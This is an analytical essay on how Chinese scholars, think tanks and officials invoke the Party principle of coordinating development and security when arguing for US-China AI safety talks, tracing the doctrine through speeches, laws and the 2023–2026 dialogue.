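# Development and security in Chinese arguments for AI safety talks with the United States

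## The principle, the people who use it, and the talks they argue for

The Chinese Communist Party requires its officials to plan economic development and national security together, on the theory that neither lasts without the other. It calls this principle *coordinating development and security* (统筹发展和安全, tongchou fazhan he anquan), though "coordinating" is often translated as "balancing". The principle applies to artificial intelligence as well as to trade, energy and grain. Since 2023 the Chinese and American governments have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, let the talks lapse, and agreed to them again. A small group of Chinese scholars, scientists and institutes has publicly argued that the talks should go ahead. They often draw on the Party's principle, arguing that cooperation on safety protects China's development rather than limiting it.

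On 13 May 2026, the day Donald Trump began a visit to China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* summarised it in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The essay argues that advances in AI, quantum computing, blockchain and biotechnology are creating both new opportunities for development and new kinds of risk. It cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, and the American model Mythos to show that general-purpose AI is improving fast. It warns that if people lost control of such systems, the harm could reach nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security. It adds that only China and the United States have the means to bring other countries to workable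 rules.

In that argument, AI's opportunities and risks come as a pair, and China and the United States should manage the risks. The argument does not require China to build less AI or to build it more slowly.

Not every advocate writes this way. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argued for the same talks by citing shared risks and the danger that one government mistakes the other's technical accident for an attack. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Her essay, written in English, never uses the Party's phrase, perhaps only because there is less need for it when writing for foreign readers.

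### One principle, and one word for safety and security

In practice, the principle requires officials who promote an industry to consider what could go wrong, and officials who write security rules to consider how those rules could harm the economy. It gives no formula for cases where the two goals conflict. Chinese AI documents use a similar phrase, *equal emphasis on development and security* (发展和安全并重), which appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international AI rules. This phrase doesn't resolve such conflicts either, and a ministry can cite it to tighten or loosen a rule.

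The second term in the pair, *anquan* (安全), is hard to translate because it covers both "safety", which English uses for accidents, and "security", which English uses for threats from enemies. Food safety is a kind of anquan and so is national security, and Chinese doctrine ranks political security, the protection of Party rule, first among the kinds of national security. Depending on context, "AI anquan" can therefore refer to a model slipping out of human control, a hacker using a model, or a chatbot producing politically forbidden text.

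When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's *anquan fengxian* (安全风险), which can be correctly translated as either "safety risks" or "security risks", according to the Xinhua report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). His next clause, that AI must always remain under human control, makes safety the more likely emphasis but does not exclude security. Xiao's English essay keeps both senses in several places by using "AI safety and security", but elsewhere uses "AI safety" or "AI security" alone.

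Experts from the two countries have already found that agreeing on vocabulary takes effort. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on military and security uses of AI since October 2019. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms for a shared glossary and the American side 42, and that the two had agreed on joint interpretations of 25. The first six they discussed in Munich in February 2024 were mostly terms for weapons and automation, such as "lethality" and "unmanned systems".

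The breadth of *anquan* helps advocates write about loss of control under a heading that officials already treat as a matter of state. It also causes trouble, because the Chinese term for securitisation, *anquanhua*, has the same root, and Beijing uses it for American export controls on chips and other technology. Chinese officials and scholars therefore often ask for more attention to *anquan* while objecting to too much of it. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that on 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and opposed the overuse of securitisation. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also called for talks, on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.

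### How official wording works

Chinese politics relies unusually heavily on fixed phrases, which Party writers call *tifa* (提法), or "formulations". The leadership introduces them in the general secretary's speeches, reports to Party congresses and Central Committee decisions, where drafting teams argue over single words. Ministries, provinces, state media and public universities then repeat them in their own plans, and the Party's propaganda department tells editors which wording is current. Party members, including many senior academics, also face disciplinary pressure, because Party rules have made "improper discussion" of the central leadership's policies an offence since 2015.

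In Shenzhen in 2026, Xi reminded Trump that the two of them had defined their countries' relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability", and had then said this meant "respect, fairness and reciprocity". By 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had described the planned AI dialogue as grounded in the same three words, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Three days later, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, expressed hope that cooperation in technology would become a new support for constructive strategic stability. Wang Yi repeated the whole formula in November.

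CICIR had used the first half of the phrase on the day Trump's May visit began. The institute may have known the phrase was coming, or may have helped propose it.

A scholar who words a proposal this way gains some protection. An editor can print it as a contribution to carrying out existing policy. A hostile reader can dispute how the author applies the principle, but not the principle itself. An official who likes the idea can pass it upwards without inventing a justification. The wording also limits what the scholar can propose, because anyone who invokes development and security to discuss catastrophic risk accepts that the remedy must not damage development.

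This general account of Party language does not show that any particular scholar chose the words for protection. When everyone is under pressure to repeat a phrase, a person's use of it is weak evidence of what they believe.

### The advocates

The most visible advocates work at university institutes. CISS, where Xiao works, is the most active in talks with Americans. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. CISS is closer to the state than the term "university institute" suggests. The Chinese team for the Brookings dialogue included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the military's National Defense University and a director from CICIR, and the published list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Tsinghua also houses the Institute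 for AI International Governance, which focuses more on regulation than on military questions. Its best-known scholar, Xue Lan, has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance. At Fudan, Cai is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Tsinghua and Fudan are both public universities under the Ministry of Education.

State think tanks are even closer to the government. Foreign specialists commonly link CICIR to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and read its essays partly as official signals. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. At Davos in January 2026, one of the academy's researchers, Zhao Hai, called for the two governments to revive their official AI dialogue, which they did four months later.

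The scientists draw their authority from technical work. They include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who moved to Tsinghua. They have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. State universities and academies employ most of them, and some advise government bodies, but they do not speak for a ministry.

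Concordia AI is a non-governmental AI safety organisation in Beijing with no official rank. It operates under the same limits on publishing as everyone else in China. It also runs *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from which many foreigners learn what Chinese experts think. Because Concordia advocates for talks, it has an interest in showing that Chinese experts are open to them.

These people do not all want the same talks. Xiao considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics where the risk is clearly shared: comparing methods of safety evaluation, rehearsing crises, agreeing on terms, and notifying each other of incidents. Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao would start from what the two governments have already agreed about nuclear weapons, bring in the other nuclear powers, and work out detailed red lines, meaning uses of AI that both sides rule out in advance. Cai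 says China would exchange safety information on equal terms but would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone, and that the Global South must have a place in whatever follows. As *China-US launch AI dialogue* cautions, none of this is government policy.

### The official talks, from 2023 to November 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to set up government talks on AI when they met at the Filoli estate in California in November 2023. The two sides met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Safety in China* credits the Geneva meeting with that result, though the link is hard to prove from outside. The official channel was then inactive for two years.

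At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks. They did not take place in that time, and in early September Xiao wrote that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI. She partly blamed Beijing, which in her view had not publicly set out a clear agenda and so was leaving Washington to shape it. A scholar at a Chinese state university can evidently criticize the government's diplomacy in print, at least in English and when the criticism is that it has done too little of something the leadership approved.

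Days before the September summit in Washington, Chinese and US trade negotiators discussed AI during their consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents and a standing dialogue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described it as a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI". The White House, which prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised a meeting by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

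Accounts differ on whether that would be the first meeting or the second. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, counts a September session under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the first. The US administration spoke of inaugural talks in November. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first session would take place, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

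Expectations were modest. On 10 November, Bessent predicted an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel can work, each government needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other.

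Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. They put very little about AI in writing. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI risks and the two leaders agreed to draft an action plan, but the plan covers the whole US-China relationship. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least some minimal limits on the technology. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Zhang (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

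Bessent made the largest claim a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but so far it is an oral understanding that rests on the American side's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compared Bessent's account with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's, which mentions human control but no specific limit on military systems.

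The dialogue session was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN dated the session 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for later that month. Both articles appeared before 27 November, so neither shows whether the session took place or what resulted from it.

### Three readings of the framing

By the autumn of 2026 the state was making much the same argument as the advocates. The Economic Daily commentary of 1 October recommended the new dialogue both as a way to control risk and as a way to give the two countries' AI industries a stable environment in which to grow. That leaves three ways to understand a Chinese scholar who argues for talks in these terms, and the best way to test them is to compare what the same people sign abroad with what they write at home.

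- **Tactical cover:** the scholar worries mainly about AI risk and borrows the Party's principle because it makes the proposal safe to voice.
- **Sincere belief:** the scholar really does think that China cannot develop AI for long without making it safe, and that it cannot make it safe without talking to the Americans.
- **The state's own message:** the argument originates with the government, and the scholar carries it to audiences that would discount it coming from an official.

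## What Party documents and laws say about development, security and AI

Xi Jinping introduced the principle that the advocates invoke in his speeches on national security, and it entered China's economic plans about seven years later. He wanted to give security more weight in a system that had long rewarded officials for economic growth. A scholar who cites the principle to ask for more attention to AI risk is therefore using it for close to its original purpose, although Xi's own main concern was the survival of Party rule.

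### From a security speech to an economic plan

In 1992 Deng Xiaoping told officials that development was the "hard truth" (发展才是硬道理), and for decades afterwards the Party judged local leaders largely by economic growth. Xi began to qualify this priority on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Commission for National Security. In the official English version of his remarks, *A Holistic Approach to National Security*, he called development the foundation of security and security "a precondition" for development, though the Chinese word, 条件, is the slightly weaker "condition". He named eleven kinds of security, including political, military, ecological and nuclear security, and called political security the "fundamental task". The list included science and technology but not AI.

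The verb "coordinate" appeared later that year, when Xi told a conference on foreign affairs to coordinate "the two major matters" of development and security. By February 2017 he was using the phrase in its present form, according to a collection of his remarks that Lanzhou University's Party propaganda department compiled for study groups in April 2025. In October 2017 he told the 19th Party Congress that coordinating the two, while staying alert to danger in times of peace, was "a major principle" of how the Party governs.

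Economic officials were slow to follow Xi. *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought* (2023), from the Center for Strategic Translation, an American group that translates Party texts, traces the delay using research by the analyst Howard Wang. For several years the new slogans appeared only in security documents, or in the security sections of general ones. The 13th Five-Year Plan, the economic plan of 2016, kept the older formula that development is the Party's "first priority" (第一要务). Xi himself returned to growth-centred language in several major speeches. Wang concluded that the leadership was still building agreement around the new wording between 2014 and 2019. The Center's editors also suggest that the delay may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term. They attribute his eventual success partly to the officials he promoted and partly to falling growth and the trade war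 with the United States, which made it harder to keep believing in trade and investment.

The Central Committee made the principle part of economic policy on 29 October 2020, when it adopted its proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan. In his explanation of the draft, Xi told the meeting that he had led the drafting group. Jie Dalei, who teaches international relations at Peking University, notes that leaders had called for coordinating development and security before. The proposals now made the principle part of the guiding ideology for all economic and social development and devoted their thirteenth part to it. The full plan, released in 2021, was the first five-year plan with a section on the principle.

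On 31 December 2020 Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, explained the new line on development and security in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. He compared the two to the wheels of a cart and told the Party to start planning how to build security work into different sectors of the economy. The Center for Strategic Translation points out that this would give his own bureaucracy a say in economic planning. In the same month Xi gave the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, ten requirements for national security work. The fourth was to coordinate development and security, and the fifth was to put political security first.

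### The wording enters the law

Article 13 of the Data Security Law, which the standing committee of China's legislature passed in June 2021, commits the state to coordinating development and security. Under the article, using data and developing the data industry should promote data security, which should in turn protect both activities. The article applies to every kind of data business and has no special rule for AI.

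The Interim Measures for generative AI services, China's first rules for chatbots and image generators, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security and to combining innovation with governance by law. It also promises "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎) supervision that varies with the type and level of risk. Regulators added this clause in the same revision that relaxed the rules. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in April 2023 had no such clause and required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version asks them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality.

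In the month that the regulators published those measures, Xi sent officials a written instruction on internet policy that put more weight on control. He repeated the call to coordinate development and security, alongside the maxim that being able to control the internet is "the hard truth" (管得住是硬道理), according to the Lanzhou reader. The maxim adapts Deng's well-known saying that development is the hard truth.

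### "Coordinate" and "equal emphasis"

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Xi to the Commission for National Security | 既重视发展问题，又重视安全问题 | attention to development and also to security |
| May 2014 | Xi on Asian security | 发展和安全并重 | equal emphasis on development and security |
| November 2014 | Xi to the foreign affairs conference | 统筹发展安全两件大事 | coordinate the two major matters of development and security |
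| October 2017 | Xi to the 19th Party Congress | 统筹发展和安全 | coordinate development and security |
| October 2020 | Central Committee proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan | 统筹发展和安全 | coordinate development and security |
| June 2021 | Data Security Law, Article 13 | 统筹发展和安全 | coordinate development and security |
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures, Article 3 | 发展和安全并重 | equal emphasis on development and security |
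| February 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | 发展是硬道理、安全也是硬道理 | development is the hard truth, and so is security |

Both wordings go back to 2014, but their meanings differ. *Tongchou* (统筹), a verb used in planning, means to consider several tasks together and arrange them as one whole. Whoever does the arranging can still put one task first this year and another the next. *Bingzhong* (并重) means "both weighty". Taken literally, it is stricter, since an official who openly ranked growth above security, or security above growth, would contradict it.

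In practice, Party writers treat development and security together and give both top priority. One Chinese text, reproduced in translation in Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, lists equal emphasis on the two as one of the goals of coordinating them. A few lines later, it calls development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top matter" (头等大事).

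Chinese AI documents for foreign readers tend to use the phrase "equal emphasis", the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative. One likely reason is that readers can understand it without knowing Party doctrine, whereas "coordinating" is part of a national security theory that also puts political security first. Nothing suggests that the drafters meant "equal emphasis" as a different policy.

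None of these texts sets a level of danger at which growth must wait, or a level of economic cost at which officials must relax a safety rule. Instead, they make each aim a condition of the other. Xi did this in 2014, and Article 13 does it for data. The text on Sinocism does it with different roles, making security the premise (前提) of development and development the guarantee of security. At times Xi has stated only one of the two conditions, as in January 2016, when he told senior officials that nothing else was possible without security and stability.

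Suppose testers find that a Chinese company's new model can help a novice break into the software that runs a power grid. An official can cite the principle to argue for delaying the release, because a blackout would badly damage the economy and might turn the public against AI. A colleague can cite it to argue for going ahead, because a delay would leave Chinese industry relying on foreign models that Washington could cut off. The principle doesn't settle their disagreement, so the decision goes to someone more senior.

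The colleague's argument has strong official support. In 2022 the Central Propaganda Department and the office of the Central National Security Commission sent Party committees a manual on Xi's security theory. The Center for Strategic Translation published one chapter as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. The chapter calls advanced science and technology a "matter of our survival", describes foreign chokeholds on Chinese supply chains as the economy's "Achilles' heel", and warns that China will lose in global competition without more innovation. On this view, slow technological progress is a security risk, so anyone who proposes slowing AI has to answer a security objection as well as an economic one.

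Some Chinese scholars discuss relationships between development and security that the doctrine leaves out. Jie sets aside the official context and describes three ways the two could relate in theory, of which mutual reinforcement is only the first. An article on the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese site for Party theory, complains that much research starts from the unity of the two aims and pays too little attention to the opposition between them. Scholars in China can therefore write, at least in general terms, that the aims conflict, but it is harder for them to argue that security should come before developing a particular technology the leadership wants.

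### What the leadership has said about AI itself

Xi applied this framework to AI well before ChatGPT was released. In October 2018 he led a Politburo study session on AI, one of the regular meetings at which leaders hear from an expert and Xi sets out the official line. He called AI a strategic technology for China's next stage of growth and asked officials to study and prevent its potential risks, so that it would be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Most official statements since then have followed the same order, growth first and safeguards second, with no suggestion that the safeguards might slow the growth.

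The Central Committee's third plenum, in July 2024, was more specific. Its decision on economic reform called for an AI safety supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度). The decision placed this call in its part on national security, under public safety and next to cybersecurity, and dealt with AI as an industry elsewhere. The official study guide to the decision was blunter, telling officials to give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. For an advocate of talks, this is probably the most useful sentence in the official record, because it acknowledges that growth can reduce safety and gives safety priority when the two conflict. But the study guide is not binding as the decision is, and it did not specify how much growth officials should give up or who would judge.

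In February 2025 Xi told the Politburo that development was the hard truth "and so is security". He also listed AI safety as a public safety task, in the same sentence as disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Its place in that list suggests a concern with accidents and consumer protection more than espionage. But Xi put political security first in the same speech, as emphasised in the summary by Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

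Two months later the Politburo held another study session on AI. Xi said the technology brought opportunities and risks that were both unprecedented. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. In May the government's first white paper on national security listed AI among more than twenty fields of security and called for systems to supervise and evaluate it. According to *AI Safety in China*, the white paper did not name specific types of AI risk, and it objected to stretching the idea of national security too far, a complaint Beijing usually directs at Washington.

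Legislators moved more slowly. In its annual plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council promised a draft AI Law. In the 2025 plan, it replaced this with a vaguer commitment to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led one group of scholars drafting a model law, denied that the project had stalled. She argued that the government now preferred to amend existing laws and issue small, targeted rules before attempting a comprehensive law.

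The first large amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025, fits her description. It added Article 20, on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, and to improving ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity, and it gives AI developers no new legal duties, as *AI Safety in China* notes.

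In the same month the Central Committee adopted proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The proposals retain the coordination of development and security as one of the plan's guiding principles. On AI, they call for a nationwide "AI Plus" (人工智能+) programme to spread the technology through industry and public services, and for better laws, policies and ethical codes. Officials presented the plan mainly as a programme for growth. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, Wu Dong, told a conference in November 2025 that the priorities were basic research, key technologies, industrial growth and wider use, and added that innovation must go together with responsibility. At the same conference Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, said that strong security "does not constrain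 innovation — it safeguards it", an argument that advocates of talks with the United States could also make.

### Which aim wins in practice

Foreign analysts have mostly concluded that the principle made security a higher priority. CSIS's *Ideological Security as National Security* describes Xi's security theory as a "national security–first" outlook that brings economics, technology and culture into security policy. Before one of the legislature's annual sessions, Choyleva wrote in *Security is Still China's Top Priority, Not the Economy* that local officials should expect a mixed message that placed security above growth.

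He (2022), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagreed after reading Xi's report to that year's Party Congress, and called the two aims complementary. The objection rests mainly on the report's wording, which would present the aims as complementary whatever officials were doing. The 2022 manual is better evidence. It assured officials that economic development "is still our essential and foundational work", but it also devoted a chapter to the principle because, in the Center for Strategic Translation's reading, so many officials were struggling to apply it. That suggests a real change in what the Party asked of officials who had built their careers on growth figures.

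Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, describe China's AI policy as swinging between control and growth in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). In their account, Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it feels behind or the economy is weak. It let companies expand quickly after the national AI plan of 2017, then tightened control during the crackdown on internet companies that began in late 2020. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Chinese companies seem behind when the economy was weak, and regulators eased off again.

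DeepSeek complicated this pattern. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and Chinese leaders regained confidence in the country's AI. By Singer and Sheehan's account, that confidence should have brought tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which was a reason for leniency.

The official texts of 2025 support the idea of two opposite pulls, as safety gained a firmer place in doctrine while the legal burden on companies hardly changed. After DeepSeek's success, Xi put AI safety on the public safety agenda and asked for emergency systems, going further than he had on AI risk in 2018. Over the same months, the State Council dropped its promise of a draft AI Law, and the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law without adding duties for developers. Other explanations are possible, including Zhang's argument about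 legislative method, and one year is a short test of a theory about swings that take several years. But if Singer and Sheehan are right, advocates should find it easiest to ask for stronger safety measures when China is doing well and hardest when it feels it is falling behind.

### What an advocate can infer, and what remains with the leadership

A scholar can cite several of Xi's statements to argue that AI safety talks with Washington would carry out existing policy. Xi has listed AI safety as a public safety task. In October 2015 he warned that a major risk which China could not withstand might interrupt its progress towards prosperity, so there is a precedent in his speeches for arguing that an AI disaster would set back development. In 2014 he asked officials to care for "the common security of the world" as well as China's own. This was one of five pairs of aims he set out when he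 introduced his security theory, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *What is the deeper significance of the phrase leverage the new security*. The monitoring and emergency systems that Xi requested in April 2025 also support the case for talks, because China can't warn another government about an AI incident that it has failed to detect.

Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, shows that an advocate of AI safety talks needs to add little to the official position. Yao Xu is secretary general of the Fudan centre where Cai Cuihong is deputy director. He warns that AI risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that bad governance could stifle innovation. His answer is the official one, "two hands, both strong", and he includes dialogue with developed countries on AI risks as part of it. He does not explain what to do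 if either innovation or security has to give way.

Recasting proposals in this language is also normal inside the Party. The 2022 manual defends policies on inequality, pollution and innovation as matters of national security, though Xi had earlier justified them on grounds of fairness, clean air and growth. The Center's editors could not tell whether the new reasons were sincere or had been added afterwards to get a reluctant bureaucracy to act.

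The Party's leaders keep the decisions that would matter most in a crisis. None of these documents specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop, and none gives independent experts the power to make that judgment. The first of Xi's ten requirements of December 2020 was the Party's "absolute leadership" (绝对领导) over national security work. An advocate can therefore argue that a risk is serious enough to endanger development, but only the Party's leaders can decide that it is.

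## How advocates argue that safety talks serve China's development

An advocate of talks with Washington has to persuade the Party's leaders that talking would help China. The argument combines five claims, although advocates seldom make all of them in one place:

1. Falling behind in AI would itself endanger China.
2. A serious accident would set AI back, so development depends on safety.
3. Some AI risks cross borders, so China cannot contain them with rules at home.
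4. China therefore gains from discussing those risks with the United States, the other leading AI power.
5. The two governments can do this without revealing their core technology.

The claims about falling behind and about accidents stay close to official doctrine. That doctrine does not require China to talk to the United States, so advocates have to make the case for talks themselves.

### From keeping up to talking

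Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, argued in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("AI: the application and governance of a strategic technology"), an essay from late 2023 or later, that major powers must always stay in the leading group in AI. He reasoned that leaders use their technical advantage to win markets, which strengthens them further and makes it harder for others to catch up. In December 2024, a CICIR specialist on Xi's security theory listed developing AI more slowly than other countries among the risks to national security, alongside deepfakes and cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

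Lu's claim about accidents is milder than the slogan that there can be no development without safety. He wrote that if China handles AI's safety problems badly, people will lose confidence in developing it. He gave no example of an accident holding back a whole industry, though nuclear power after Chernobyl would be an obvious one. He also wrote that the dangers were no reason to halt the technology, and that China should respond by understanding AI faster and governing it better. He quoted the Politburo's July 2023 call for the "safe development" of AI as a sign of official support for expanding the industry.

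In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written just before Trump's May visit, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua's CISS conceded that "no major power wants to fall behind" but argued that some risks cross borders and are too large for any country to handle alone. She wrote that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier to carry out and may give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Chinese regulators can inspect a Chinese company's model, but they have no authority over an American one that helps someone make a virus.

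Her colleague Sun Chenghao has made the fullest argument that China gains from cooperation. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues that CISS published in June 2026. Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors. He has in mind risks such as loss of control, models nobody can interpret, terrorists' use of AI, and deepfakes that destroy social trust. He suggests that the two governments develop a classification of these risks that other countries could accept, discuss unemployment caused by automation, and run joint projects in areas such as disease forecasting. He denies that this would create a "G2" in which two powers govern AI for everyone.

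Sun used to connect talks with development more directly. In October 2024, *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all* (Sun and Sun, 2024) described the two countries as technically complementary. The United States led in chips, cloud computing and training talent, while China excelled at computer vision and had filed six times as many patent applications for generative AI. It argued that dialogue between their industries would therefore "advance technological progress". The 2026 essay still discusses shared risks but doesn't mention complementary technologies. Perhaps Sun judged that technical exchange had become politically hopeless, but the omission may also reflect the two pieces' different lengths and purposes.

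These writers imply through their choice of topics that talks would leave core technology alone, though none says so outright. Sun considers nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities too sensitive for the two sides to be open about soon, and would do as much as possible in less sensitive areas. Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng had proposed much the same order in January 2024, in an article that a CSIS project translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They saw more room for agreement on "non-traditional security" problems, such as crime and terrorism, than on military questions. The two sides could, for instance, compare ways of identifying AI-generated video or share what each had learned from regulating AI at home.

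Wang and Zhu also thought predictions that a super-intelligent AI would wipe out humanity sounded somewhat like science fiction. They still wanted talks, partly because the international community expected the major powers to prevent loss of control over AI.

Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the best example of an exchange that would reveal very little. His essay for the CISS collection describes a short message that one government could send the other during an AI incident. It would give the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender was about who had caused the incident, any signs of faked evidence, and the steps taken to contain the incident. The sender would not need to disclose a model's code, its training data or the chips it ran on. Qi also hopes that the two sides might later share some of their methods for testing military AI. The claim about core technology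 is weaker there, because a detailed test result shows what a system can do and where it fails.

### Xiao's article in English and in Chinese

Xiao's longer article on the talks, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, appeared in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026. CISS posted it on 3 September with a Chinese translation above the English, noting that the translation was for reference only. The translation shows how a Tsinghua institute was willing to present her argument to Chinese readers, though it is not a separate essay written for them.

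| Claim | What Xiao writes | Nearest official wording |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind is dangerous | She does not claim this. She describes American shock at how close Chinese models have come. | None |
| An accident would set development back | She does not claim this. She fears that an accident could lead to retaliation and a wider security crisis. | None, though she praises two Chinese AI leaders for stressing "long-term development" and safety evaluation |
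| Risks cross borders | Neither AI risks nor effective ways of managing them stop at national borders. | None |
| China gains from talks | Talks are a "strategic necessity" that would reduce misunderstanding and avoidable crises for both countries. | Xi's call to keep AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控), quoted earlier in the article |
| Core technology can stay out of it | She proposes emergency contact points, incident reporting, voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and work on protecting children. | None |

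Like the English version, the Chinese one never mentions "coordinating" development and security or giving them "equal emphasis", and the idea itself is largely missing. Xiao argues from the danger of a crisis between two governments that distrust each other, and her argument would hold even if AI did nothing for the Chinese economy. China's development is relevant mainly to her request that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks. She writes that this would make the talks go better. It would also help Chinese AI companies, whatever the talks achieved.

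The two versions differ in small ways. "AI safety and security" becomes the single term 人工智能安全, because Chinese uses 安全 for both. The translation adds a sentence noting that the Foreign Ministry had used the same wording as Xi on risk awareness and misuse. It also softens Xiao's complaint about Beijing's lack of a public agenda. In English, this leaves the United States to shape "much of the international narrative", while in Chinese the United States shapes it only "to a certain extent" (在一定程度上). The English calls the long gap in official talks "remarkable", while the Chinese says only that it had attracted the world's attention.

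### Who uses the official wording

Yao Xu of Fudan University uses the official pairing explicitly in his article for Beijing Review, a state magazine in English, where he writes of "advancing development while safeguarding security". He develops this into a "full-cycle" model of governance, in which developers consider security from the start of research, regulators adjust their supervision to how a system is used, and the system is monitored once it is running. But he says much less than Xiao about talks with Washington. He sees dialogue with developed countries as covering matters such as transparency and accountability, and calls China's agenda with the Global South "even more pressing".

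Advocates sometimes leave out the Party's phrase even when they write in Chinese, so they don't seem to be dropping it just for foreigners. It is missing from Lu's essay, from Wang and Zhu's original article in the magazine World Affairs, and from the Chinese record of what Fu Ying of CISS told audiences in Paris in February 2025. That record, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit"), describes Chinese policy as balancing encouraging innovation with controlling risk.

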